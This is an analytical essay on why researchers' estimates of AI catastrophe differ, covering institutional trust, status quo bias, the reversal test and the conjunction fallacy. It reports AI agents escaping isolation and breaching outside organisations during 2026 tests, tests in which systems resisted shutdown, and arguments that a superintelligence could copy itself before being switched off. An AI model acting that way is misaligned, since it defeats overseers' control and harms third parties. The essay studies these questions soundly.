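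*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people should take a warning seriously on weaker evidence when the possible disaster is larger. One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The paper replies that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A sceptic will distrust those probabilities, since they come partly from the people giving the warning. But the researcher in the example gives the prediction a 7.5 per cent chance herself, and that is enough for her to conclude that it deserves more of her time.

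### Objections and incredulity

Someone who objects to an argument gives a reason to reject one of its steps, while someone who is merely incredulous rejects only the conclusion. Thorstad's point that he would not rob a bank is an objection, because it denies that wanting power for some purposes leads to seeking it by any means. Many statements combine the two. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the idea that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", which is not a reason to reject it. But she added that she expected a superintelligent system to care about human values, which denies one of the steps in Carlsmith's argument.

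Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote Mitchell's remarks and restate three common media arguments as numbered premises. The first is that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI already does. They find little evidence for this, noting that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Even if such talk is distracting, the risk could still be real, so the argument gives no reason to lower one's P(doom).

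Another argument is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, so society should correct those failings and needn't spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every mistake counts as a human failing, the claim is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Finding out which failings matter most might require studying takeover. Like the first argument, this one is mainly about where to direct money and attention.

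The remaining argument, that humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous system, does bear on the probability. The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building one, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would by definition be better than humans at planning and persuasion, and could copy itself elsewhere before anyone reached the switch. They see more hope in choosing not to build it, but developers may not recognise a dangerous system in advance, and competition discourages them from holding back. No leading company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

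Their answer about the switch works only if the system is already far better than people at almost everything. A sceptic could reply that weaker systems would misbehave first, and that people would learn from this in time. That disagreement is about evidence, and neither side needs to find the other's view absurd. The paper's conclusion that the three arguments "fall short" also applies only to popular arguments, not to more technical ones such as Thorstad's. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute.

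Even a good objection can't justify extreme confidence, because it might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose someone believes the risk is one in a million because people could switch off a dangerous system. They also accept a 5 per cent chance that this reasoning is flawed, in which case they would put the risk at 10 per cent. Their overall estimate should then be about 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the original figure and comes almost entirely from the possibility of a mistake. The same calculation also lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe but has a 50 per cent chance of being sound, and the risk would otherwise be 10 per cent, the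 overall estimate is about 55 per cent.

Bensinger thinks that the machine learning field fails to take the risk seriously partly because it feels weird and abstract. A reader of his post thought it fairer to say that many of these researchers doubt that theoretical arguments can support strong conclusions without more direct data. Such a researcher could sound like someone who finds AI takeover absurd, but the two should respond differently to evidence. Controlled tests in which AI systems resisted shutdown should sway a researcher who was waiting for data, whereas someone put off by the strange conclusion might dismiss those tests too. To be consistent, researchers who doubt abstract arguments should also doubt the reassuring ones, including the argument that a superintelligent system would care about human values.

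## Trusting institutions to manage the risk

People can find the case for AI risk coherent and still give it little thought because they expect somebody else to deal with the risk. A machine learning researcher who says "they'll sort it out" may think that AI companies will hold back dangerous systems, and that regulators will step in if they don't. She may instead be reassured that most of her colleagues seem unworried. Or she may expect engineers to fix faults as they turn up, in which case it matters less how responsible the companies are.

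Different evidence bears on each of these beliefs. If a company breaks a promise, a researcher has reason to trust companies less, but not to doubt that engineers can repair a faulty model. If she learns that her colleagues never read the arguments, she should defer to them less. If one of her beliefs stays the same whatever the relevant evidence, she probably holds it out of habit.

### Trust and knowledge

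Institutional trust is close to what Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) call social trust in *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception*. It saves people the effort of assessing a risk themselves. Most microwave owners don't know how much radiation their oven leaks, but they assume that someone has set a safe limit and that the manufacturer keeps to it.

The psychologists Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich studied when people rely on this kind of trust. They asked 91 students at an American university to rate the risk and benefit of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each, and their trust in the authorities that manage it. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), they report that trust was strongly correlated with the risks and benefits students saw in hazards they knew little about, but they found no significant correlation for hazards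 the students knew well.

The students also tended to see beneficial things as less risky, although many useful things, such as surgery, are dangerous. This link weakened once Siegrist and Cvetkovich controlled for trust. Someone who trusts the authorities may assume that a technology is both safe and worth having.

The study had only 91 participants, and the students judged their own knowledge. In a sample that size, a correlation weaker than about 0.2 would not normally count as significant, so the students may have relied on trust a little even for familiar hazards. Beliefs about risk could also influence trust, since a person who already thinks microwave ovens are harmless has no reason to distrust the regulator. In a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2019) acknowledges that researchers have often questioned how important trust is, and adds that the form of trust people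 rely on matters.

Experts' knowledge of AI makes them rely less on trust only if it is about the hazard in question. A machine learning researcher knows from experience how often a model invents a reference, so her opinion of regulators shouldn't affect her estimate. She has no such experience of AI systems seeking power, or of governments responding to a warning about it, and on those questions she may rely on trust about as much as a student rating an unfamiliar technology. Safety researchers know the arguments about AI takeover better, but many of them know no more than machine learning researchers about how a regulator works.

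The finding implies that trust will be related to P(doom) in both groups, and much less to estimates of everyday faults. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a survey could do so by asking the same people about their trust, knowledge and estimates.

Distrust can also be a shortcut for judging risk. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* that conflicts over risk come from distrust of the people who analyse and manage it, not from public ignorance or irrationality. He sees these conflicts as a side effect of participatory democracy, made worse by social and technological changes that destroy trust. A safety researcher might raise her estimate of AI risk because she distrusts AI companies, without examining how a catastrophe would happen.

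### How experts weigh risk against benefit

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the public. Each participant judged 15 scenarios from a list of 71, which included AI creating many jobs and AI considering humans a threat. They rated on six-point scales how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and felt more positive about them.

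The two groups also combined risk and benefit differently. Leaving out a constant and a scaling factor, their overall judgements followed

overall judgement = benefit − w × risk

where w was about one half for the public and one third for the experts. If a scenario became three points riskier, its benefit would have to rise by one and a half points to keep the public's opinion of it the same, but by only one point for the experts. The experts saw less risk, and the risk they did see counted for less.

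Institutional trust could produce both results. Someone who expects engineers and regulators to contain a problem has a reason to rate it as less risky and to worry less about any remaining risk. But the scenarios described what AI might do, not who would manage it, so the ratings don't show why the experts were more relaxed. They may know more about the technology, or like it more because they chose to work on it.

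Other surveys have found similar optimism, and signs that experts don't assume that useful technology is safe. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Eighty-seven per cent thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the British public in an earlier survey. The paper also cites Bao and colleagues, who found that 40.9 per cent of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. This fits Siegrist and Cvetkovich's finding, since people who know a subject well should be better able to judge its risks and benefits separately.

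### Whom AI researchers trust

In a survey published in 2021, 524 researchers who had published at leading AI and machine learning conferences rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. They reported high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies and Facebook.

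These results are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the release of ChatGPT and the commercial race that followed. But they show that researchers trusted some institutions more than others, which a general habit of trusting whoever is in charge would not explain.

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024. Fifty-five per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 53 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among the public, the figures were 59 and 62 per cent. When asked to choose, 56 per cent of the experts said they worried more about too little regulation than too much.

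The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show that trust fell. McClain and colleagues also drew their experts from 21 conferences, some on policy and ethics, so not all of the experts were machine learning researchers. The results still make it unlikely that most AI experts are calm because they trust companies and regulators. An expert can distrust both and still be calm if they think AI will never be dangerous enough for that distrust to matter.

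McClain and colleagues found that 60 per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies, compared with 39 per cent of those who worked for one. The two groups had similar confidence in government, so the industry experts can't just be more trusting by nature. They may have seen good safety work that outsiders don't know about. People who distrust AI companies may also not apply to work for them, or employees may prefer to think well of their employer. In an interview, one industry expert doubted that responsibility counts for much when companies decide how quickly to release something.

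O'Donovan and colleagues found that most researchers thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects. This is a view about what should happen, and someone could hold it because they don't expect companies to behave well unless they are forced to.

No known survey has measured how much safety researchers trust these institutions. GovAI's *New Survey* covers a related subject, which is what experts think companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. However, an expert could agree with all 50 of its statements without expecting the companies to follow any of them.

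The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to a verdict from safety researchers. Seven reviewers, including Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine AI companies. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For existential safety, the highest grade was a D+, and six of the nine companies received an F. However, seven people are too few to represent the field, and the organisation that chose them has campaigned for a pause in AI development. They also graded what companies do now, so a reviewer could give a company a D+ and still expect governments to intervene before a catastrophe.

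### Going by what colleagues think

A researcher who trusts neither companies nor governments may still be reassured by colleagues. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers in companies and universities agreed at similar rates that computer scientists are best placed to understand the risks of AI. If that is true, it makes sense for a computer scientist who hasn't studied the risks to adopt the view of those who have.

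The reliability of a majority view depends on how many people reached it independently. Suppose 101 researchers face a yes/no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly if they study it. If all of them study it independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If only five do, and the other 96 copy the majority of those five, the group will be right about 68 per cent of the time.

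The copied answer would look more convincing, because copying would produce a majority of at least 99 to 2, whereas independent study would typically split the researchers about 61 to 40. Near-unanimity among busy people is therefore weak evidence unless most of them have studied the question themselves. Likewise, if most of the staff at a safety organisation took their estimates from a few senior colleagues, the fact that everyone there is worried is weak evidence.

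A survey can reduce this problem by making people give reasons. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* saw one another's ratings and explanations without names, which the researchers hoped would limit conformity and deference to status. But people who have been copying a colleague for years may still give that colleague's opinion.

### The case for trust

Trusting an institution is reasonable when it has a long record of finding and correcting its mistakes. In aviation, investigators study serious crashes and regulators can ground an aircraft. In medicine, a company tests a new drug on a few volunteers before giving it to thousands of patients. Both systems are designed to reveal faults while the damage is still limited.

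AI companies can similarly release weaker systems before stronger ones, and try each new system with a few testers and fix problems before offering it to everyone. Mass-market software has improved this way for decades. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, argues that countermeasures will emerge as dangers do, and others expect to be able to switch off a misbehaving system. On this view, AI will develop much as aviation did, with accidents that are sometimes terrible but that society can always recover from.

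The comparison with aviation is less comforting in detail. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, regulators let the model keep flying. They grounded it the following March, after a second crash brought the death toll to 346. The American regulator had also left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. All this happened in one of the world's most carefully regulated industries, after a century of experience.

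### Competition and the missing second chance

AI companies are competing with each other, as Boeing was with Airbus. The experts in the *Prioritization* study ranked competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race for advantage and release unsafe systems, among the most severe of 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that these dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, far short of extinction.

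*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives some support to both sides. The experts also considered a future with pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, and thought only five of the 24 would still have more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Competition wasn't one of the five, so the panel thought institutions could do a good deal about it. But they gave developers and governments the most responsibility for addressing AI's risks, and thought users and the general public were the most exposed to them. A company that delays a product to test it loses customers straight away, but if it skips the testing, other people bear much of the harm.

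Competition aside, repair only works if a fault shows itself before it does irreversible damage. Suppose that AI systems will have n faults that could each cause an existential catastrophe, and that each has a chance q of causing a smaller accident first, which leads engineers to fix it. If the faults are independent, the chance that engineers catch all of them in time is

P(all caught) = q^n

| Chance of catching each fault (q) | 5 faults | 20 faults |
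|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Engineers who catch 95 per cent of dangerous faults would have an excellent record by most standards, but out of 20 such faults they would still probably miss at least one. In aviation, the missed fault would cause a crash, and the engineers would learn from it.

The faults may not be independent. Engineers who fix one could learn how to prevent several others, which would improve the odds. But if a system behaved well only during tests, many faults could go undetected at once. Someone who thinks that no fault in an AI system could cause an existential catastrophe will set n at zero, and can then be confident whatever the value of q. Their optimism comes from their view of the technology rather than from trust in institutions.

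### Events in 2026

Several events this year bear on whether AI companies deserve trust. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their systems approached certain danger levels. Anthropic did so in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Some companies made a pause conditional on what their competitors do, as one would expect from the argument about competition.

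A company could reply that stopping alone would only let a more reckless company take the lead. If so, its promise to stop could never be relied on much while rivals kept going. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as weakening before governments have a lasting replacement.

Confidence in engineers suffered in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The engineers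 were slow to notice in each case, but the accidents were survivable and give people a chance to learn before something worse happens.

OpenAI's response is better evidence for trust. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after another agent got past its internet restrictions, the company announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. In July the Future of Life Institute had noted that companies supported a pause only if rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. OpenAI paused without waiting for those conditions. Even so, a company gives up much less by pausing to repair its own safeguards than by joining a general halt, and the September incident happened after OpenAI had already paused once to improve them.

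Governments have shown they can act quickly. Within days of Anthropic releasing its Fable 5 model in June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. This counts in favour of trusting regulators. However, the department used an export-control power, and officials worried about foreign access may not be looking for the faults that concern safety researchers.

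Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted military use of its model, which suggests that a company will sometimes put a principle ahead of money. But when journalists asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted that he didn't know how the military had used the system. A company may sincerely intend to control its technology but lack the information to do so.

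McClain and colleagues surveyed experts in 2024, before any of this happened. Asking the same people the same questions again would help to separate trust based on evidence from trust based on habit, especially if the researchers also asked why they trusted the institutions. Experts who had relied on the pledges to pause should now trust the companies less, but those who had relied on engineers to learn from accidents could reasonably wait to see whether OpenAI's new safeguards work.

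## Expecting things to stay as they are

People waiting to see whether safeguards work usually carry on as before. That may be sensible, but people also do so out of habit. Status quo bias can affect both what people prefer and what they predict, and these can differ. A commuter may hate his train line, for example, and still never imagine that it could close. In the AI dispute, preferences influence what people want companies and governments to do, while predictions influence P(doom). Nearly all the experiments on status quo bias are about preferences.

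### Experiments on preferring the present state

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, students imagined inheriting a large sum and chose whether to invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some students also read that much of the money was already in one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing. When the question mentioned no existing investment, 32 per cent chose municipal bonds. The figure was 47 per cent when the money was already in those bonds and 21 per cent when it was in one of the other options.

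Only 19 students read the version that started with municipal bonds, so that comparison is weak by itself. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore fitted two equations to the results of six such questions. If N is the share of people who choose an option under neutral wording, then

share when the option is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N

share when something else is the status quo = 0.83N

If two options were equally popular, about 59 per cent of people would choose whichever was already in place. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo. An option that 10 per cent of people would choose under neutral wording gets about 25 per cent as the status quo, while one that 90 per cent would choose rises only to about 92 per cent. If the same is true of AI policy, people with firm opinions should be less prone to the bias than people who have hardly thought about the subject.

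Another question is closer to the AI dispute because the students learned that conditions had changed. They played airline managers who leased aircraft for two years, with a new economic forecast each year and no charge for changing the lease. In the cleanest version, 87 per cent of those who began with a good forecast chose a large fleet, compared with 66 per cent of those who had first planned for a bad year and then received the good forecast. However, two of the four versions showed no significant effect, and in one of those the difference was in the opposite direction. We also can't tell from the students' choices whether they doubted the new forecast or just disliked changing their plans.

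Samuelson and Zeckhauser found similar behaviour in real decisions. At the start of the 1980s, most Harvard employees had Blue Cross/Blue Shield health insurance. By 1986 it was much less popular with newcomers, but half of the employees aged 52 to 61 who had joined a plan before 1980 still had Blue Cross/Blue Shield, compared with a quarter of recent joiners of the same age. The long-standing members may have stayed to keep a doctor they liked. A similar explanation is less plausible for American academics saving for retirement, who could change how they split their contributions between two funds every year at no cost. Only 28 per cent of those surveyed had ever done so, although just one in three thought their original choice had been informed.

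In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the 1988 questions with two groups of just over 300 Americans. The bias reappeared in the questions about a road safety budget, the inheritance and a choice of academic jobs, but was barely present in the one about the colour of a car. They also calculated that the original tests had, on average, only a 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size reported, so the 1988 figures are imprecise.

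They suggest that the car question differs because a buyer who changes the colour loses nothing and knows what she will get, while someone who changes jobs may have to move house and could end up unhappy. If that is the explanation, some of the apparent bias is reasonable, because people are allowing for drawbacks that weren't in the questions. Changing AI policy also has large and uncertain drawbacks, so a researcher who wants to leave it alone isn't necessarily biased.

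### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to tell a reasonable preference for the status quo from a biased one. They developed it for the debate about genetically engineering higher human intelligence, but it is easier to follow with an example about lifespan, which the LessWrong page *reversal test* also uses.

Someone might think it would be bad for society if people typically lived to 100 instead of 80. To apply the test, we ask her whether it would be good if they lived to 60. If she says yes, she consistently favours shorter lives and there is no sign of status quo bias. She will probably say no, which means she thinks 80 is a local optimum, better than both a higher and a lower figure. Most possible lifespans are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one, which nobody chose, happened to be. Unless she can explain why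 it is, she has reason to suspect that she prefers 80 because she is used to it.

Someone who prefers the status quo may well have a good reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that the difficulty of making a change can outweigh its benefits, as it might if the United States adopted the metric system, and that the possible losses may be larger than the possible gains. For some biological traits, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, evolution may already have produced the best value.

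They add a second thought experiment to separate the cost of a change from the value of its result. A poison in the water supply will slightly lower everyone's intelligence, but a safe gene therapy makes up for the loss. Years later the poison drains away, and people are about to become cleverer than they were before it arrived. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to prevent this. Someone who would also refuse to add it can't easily maintain that greater intelligence would be bad in itself.

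The pace of AI development can go up or down, so the test applies to it. A researcher who opposes both slowing AI down and speeding it up should be able to explain why the present pace, which depends on things like competition and chip supply, is about right. She might answer that any sudden change would be disruptive. A colleague who wants slower development passes the test immediately, and so does one who wants it faster. They can't both be right, so passing is only a sign of consistency.

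The test is less useful for superhuman AI itself. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. Someone can consistently believe that slightly more capable systems would be good and vastly more capable ones disastrous. The test is also about what would be good, so it can't help anyone predict what will happen.

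### Predicting from the past

A forecaster can start from the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records on short-term questions, often do this, and they tend to give lower estimates of AI risk than specialists do. The method works well when there are many similar cases, and it helps keep people from being swayed by vivid stories.

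Expecting things to stay as they are can still give people false comfort over long periods. If a river floods in one year out of fifty, a resident who predicts "no flood" every January will be right 98 per cent of the time. But over a thirty-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 per cent. Similarly, if someone has correctly predicted each year for ten years that AI would cause no catastrophe within a year, that record is little evidence about the next thirty years.

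Human extinction has no past cases at all. One traditional way to handle this is the rule of succession, devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If an event has happened s times in n periods, the rule gives the chance that it will happen in the next period as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Our species has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 3,002, or about 0.03 per cent. But most of those centuries had no technology that could have caused extinction. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing it, and for a danger with that record the rule gives 1 in 83, or 1.2 per cent, for the next year alone. For superhuman AI, which has no record, it gives 50 per cent, a figure that nobody should believe because it comes entirely from the formula. The exercise is useful mainly because it shows how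 much the estimate depends on the choice of comparison. A researcher who thinks of AI as one more technology will start near zero, while one who thinks of it as a more capable rival species will start higher, because such rivals have often driven other species extinct.

People often compare warnings about AI to previous predictions of doom. Prophets have wrongly announced the end of the world many times, so people infer that these warnings are probably wrong too. Milder alarms about technology also have a poor reputation. According to *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, people have repeatedly worried about inventions such as novels, radios and smartphones, and often find the earlier panics amusing now. "Past alarms about technology" was one of the heuristics on Krueger's list that Shah still found compelling after learning the arguments.

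The record of false alarms gives some reason for modesty, since many sincere and intelligent people convinced themselves of something false. How much it counts against a particular warning depends on how that warning arose. A preacher who calculated a date from scripture and a machine learning researcher who worries about the results of a controlled test have little in common except their conclusion. Some of the earlier alarms, such as those about novels and radios, also weren't about extinction.

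A common reply is that people could only ever have observed failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. The failure of every such prediction so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a perfect safety record in aviation, where the rest of the world would have noticed a crash.

This reply is easy to overstate. If civilisation had a 1 per cent chance of dying out each century on 1,000 planets, and a 50 per cent chance on another 1,000, about 904 of the safer planets and one of the more dangerous ones would still be inhabited after ten centuries. Survivors on both kinds of planet would find a history without extinction, so such a history doesn't guarantee safety. But someone who knew only that she lived on one of the 905 surviving planets should be almost certain that it was one of the safer ones.

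Our own case is harder because we know of only one inhabited planet, and philosophers disagree about how much we can infer from our survival about the risks we have run. If we can infer nothing, we lose a reason to think the risk is low, but that doesn't make the risk high. Nor does the reply excuse failed predictions of mass famine or the collapse of governments by a certain year, since many people would have survived to see them come true. Survivors can also count near misses and smaller disasters. If AI is dangerous, accidents short of extinction will probably be better evidence than the absence of extinction so far.

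### Bensinger's four mindsets

In his 2023 post, Bensinger, who thinks an AI catastrophe is very likely, describes most machine learning researchers as having a vague sense that things go well by default and that nothing needs to change until the evidence is overwhelming. He doesn't believe most of them have a confident argument that AI will go well. Their attitude puzzles him because about half the researchers in a survey he cites put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. He suggests four habits of mind that might explain the attitude.

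One mistake is to confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions. Bensinger illustrates this with Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A researcher who predicts that AI will have modest effects sounds careful like the accountant, but someone deciding whether to build AI should plan like the engineer.

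The two kinds of caution can lead to opposite recommendations even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. A homeowner who gives a flood a 5 per cent chance should predict that her house will stay dry. But if a flood would cost her 200,000 pounds, she should be willing to pay up to 10,000 pounds to prevent it. Bensinger says that AI catastrophe wouldn't deserve major attention if it were very unlikely, so his point doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

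Another habit is waiting for an alarm. When a fire alarm rings, everyone in the building knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be no such alarm for AI. There would be signs of danger, but people could always dispute what they meant. Bensinger adds that each person tries to look calm while waiting for someone else to react, so the whole group stays calm.

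The events of 2026 fit this account only partly. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some of its training, so at least one company reacted to a warning sign. But people can still argue over whether the attack was a software fault, a failure of supervision or an early case of power-seeking, which is the kind of dispute Yudkowsky expected.

Bensinger also thinks researchers anchor on familiar systems. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, was harmless, but this is evidence about a far more capable system only to the extent that the two are alike. He says many researchers act as if such systems were alike, though they would not claim so.

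Samuelson and Zeckhauser observed something similar when students played a water commissioner who had to divide a limited supply between a town and its farmers. All had the same information about each side's needs. Those who read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet gave it 153,000 on average, while those who read 300,000 gave it 200,000. Both groups adjusted to the facts but stayed closer to the old figure they had read than other students did. A machine learning researcher might likewise expect future systems to be more dangerous than AlphaGo but underestimate how much more.

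The last habit is thinking of extinction in the abstract. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer can calmly discuss the end of humanity, which would include that child's death. This could explain why someone can give a high probability of catastrophe and then go back to work, but it doesn't explain why someone would give a low one, because a person can think about a remote possibility abstractly and still estimate its probability well.

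### A rival explanation

The reader of Bensinger's post who thought that many machine learning researchers distrust abstract arguments also objected that Bensinger was treating them as people who form beliefs the way he does and then make poor decisions. The reader thought that many of them never seriously consider extinction as a possible outcome. They will give a probability if asked for one in a survey, but the number may not correspond to anything they believe.

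The reader contrasted this with the early months of COVID, when some officials said there was too little evidence that masks worked. Those officials had clearly considered that masks might help, but were still unwilling to recommend them as a precaution. Bensinger's distinction between predictions and decisions describes them well, but it fits researchers less well if they have never treated extinction as a possibility to plan for.

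Both accounts are based on impressions of how machine learning researchers think rather than on measurements, and each may fit different researchers. But they have different implications, so an experimenter could compare them.

| What the experimenter does | If Bensinger is right | If the reader is right |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the same probability twice, a month apart and in different words | The answers are similar | The answers vary widely |
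| Tells researchers that respected colleagues are now worried | They become readier to speak up | Little changes |
| Shows them new test results in which a system resists shutdown | They wait for a clearer sign | They begin to take the risk seriously |

The repeated question is probably the most informative. If a researcher says 10 per cent in March and 10 per cent in April, she appears to hold a belief she isn't acting on, as Bensinger suspects. If she says 10 per cent and then 0.1 per cent, her first answer was a poor guide to what she thought. The experimenter would need to check that she wasn't just repeating an answer she remembered, and that nothing had changed her mind in between.

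The other two tests are less clear-cut, because a researcher may reasonably treat a colleague's concern as evidence and may find fault with a shutdown test for technical reasons. Including some safety researchers would help. If their probabilities were also unstable, the cause would be the difficulty of the question rather than a distrust of abstract argument.

### Which status quo?

Bensinger describes people whose attachment to the normal course of events makes them too relaxed about AI. Psychologists have found that the same attachment can make people more worried about technology. In *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, Smiley and Fisher (2022) ran four studies with 2,454 American adults recruited online. In one, participants judged an unfamiliar technology more favourably when told it was invented before they were born. In the other three, people's age when a real technology appeared strongly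 predicted their attitude to it. Smiley and Fisher propose that people see older inventions as part of the status quo and those within living memory as intruding on it.

The blog post *Status Quo Bias* (2022) uses the term in this sense, for people wary of new technology, but accepts that new technology can do real harm. A sceptic could therefore accuse safety researchers of the same bias that Bensinger attributes to their opponents. The accusation would need evidence, since Smiley and Fisher studied the general public, and many safety researchers work with new AI systems every day.

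Supporters and opponents of a halt to AI development can both describe their preferred policy as keeping things as they are. Supporters can say that a halt would preserve a world without superhuman AI. Opponents can say that companies normally build more capable systems every few months, so a halt would be the radical option. Conflicting predictions can also both assume continuity. A forecaster who expects METR's time horizons to keep doubling assumes that a trend will persist, while one who expects AI to remain a useful office tool assumes that its present role will.

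Xiao and colleagues distinguish status quo bias from a preference for doing nothing, although the two often coincide. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite evidence that people regret a bad result more if they acted than if they did nothing. A minister might therefore expect more blame for delaying a medical treatment by restricting AI than for allowing a dangerous system by leaving the law alone. But for the engineers who would build that system, doing nothing means not building it.

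An experimenter could test how much the description matters by adapting the question about the great-uncle's money. Some researchers would read that companies currently train ever larger models, and choose between continuing and stopping. Others would read that humans are currently the most capable agents on Earth, and choose between keeping it that way and allowing companies to build something more capable. The practical consequences would be the same in both versions. If more researchers supported a halt in the second version, their policy views would depend partly on which status quo they had in mind. Including safety researchers in the experiment would show whether the description affects them less.

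## Heuristics that raise the estimate of risk

Heuristics can also make people too worried about AI. A researcher may think a catastrophe is likely because she has heard a convincing story about one, because frightening images come to mind easily, because everyone she works with is worried, or because her career depends on the danger being real. Psychologists have carefully measured the effect of convincing stories, but not in AI researchers.

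### Why a detailed story sounds likely

Two things can't happen together more often than either of them happens at all. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge "A and B" to be more likely than A. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with an imaginary woman called Linda, who is outspoken and very bright and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

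Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked another group to rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to read it that way, and 82 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Only 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did so. But this training helped only when the comparison was obvious. When the two statements were mixed with six others, 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science made the error. Doctors who ranked a patient's likely symptoms made the same error 91 per cent of the time.

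The experiment closest to the AI dispute tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 per cent. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. Their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, although an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people gave too little weight to how unlikely an invasion was because it would so plausibly lead to a suspension.

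However, the forecasters who read the shorter version may not have thought of Poland, in which case their estimate was too low. The experiment shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not which is wrong. The same uncertainty affects stories about AI. Sceptics often complain that nobody can explain how a takeover would happen. A detailed explanation may lead them to overestimate the risk, or it may describe a danger they had overlooked.

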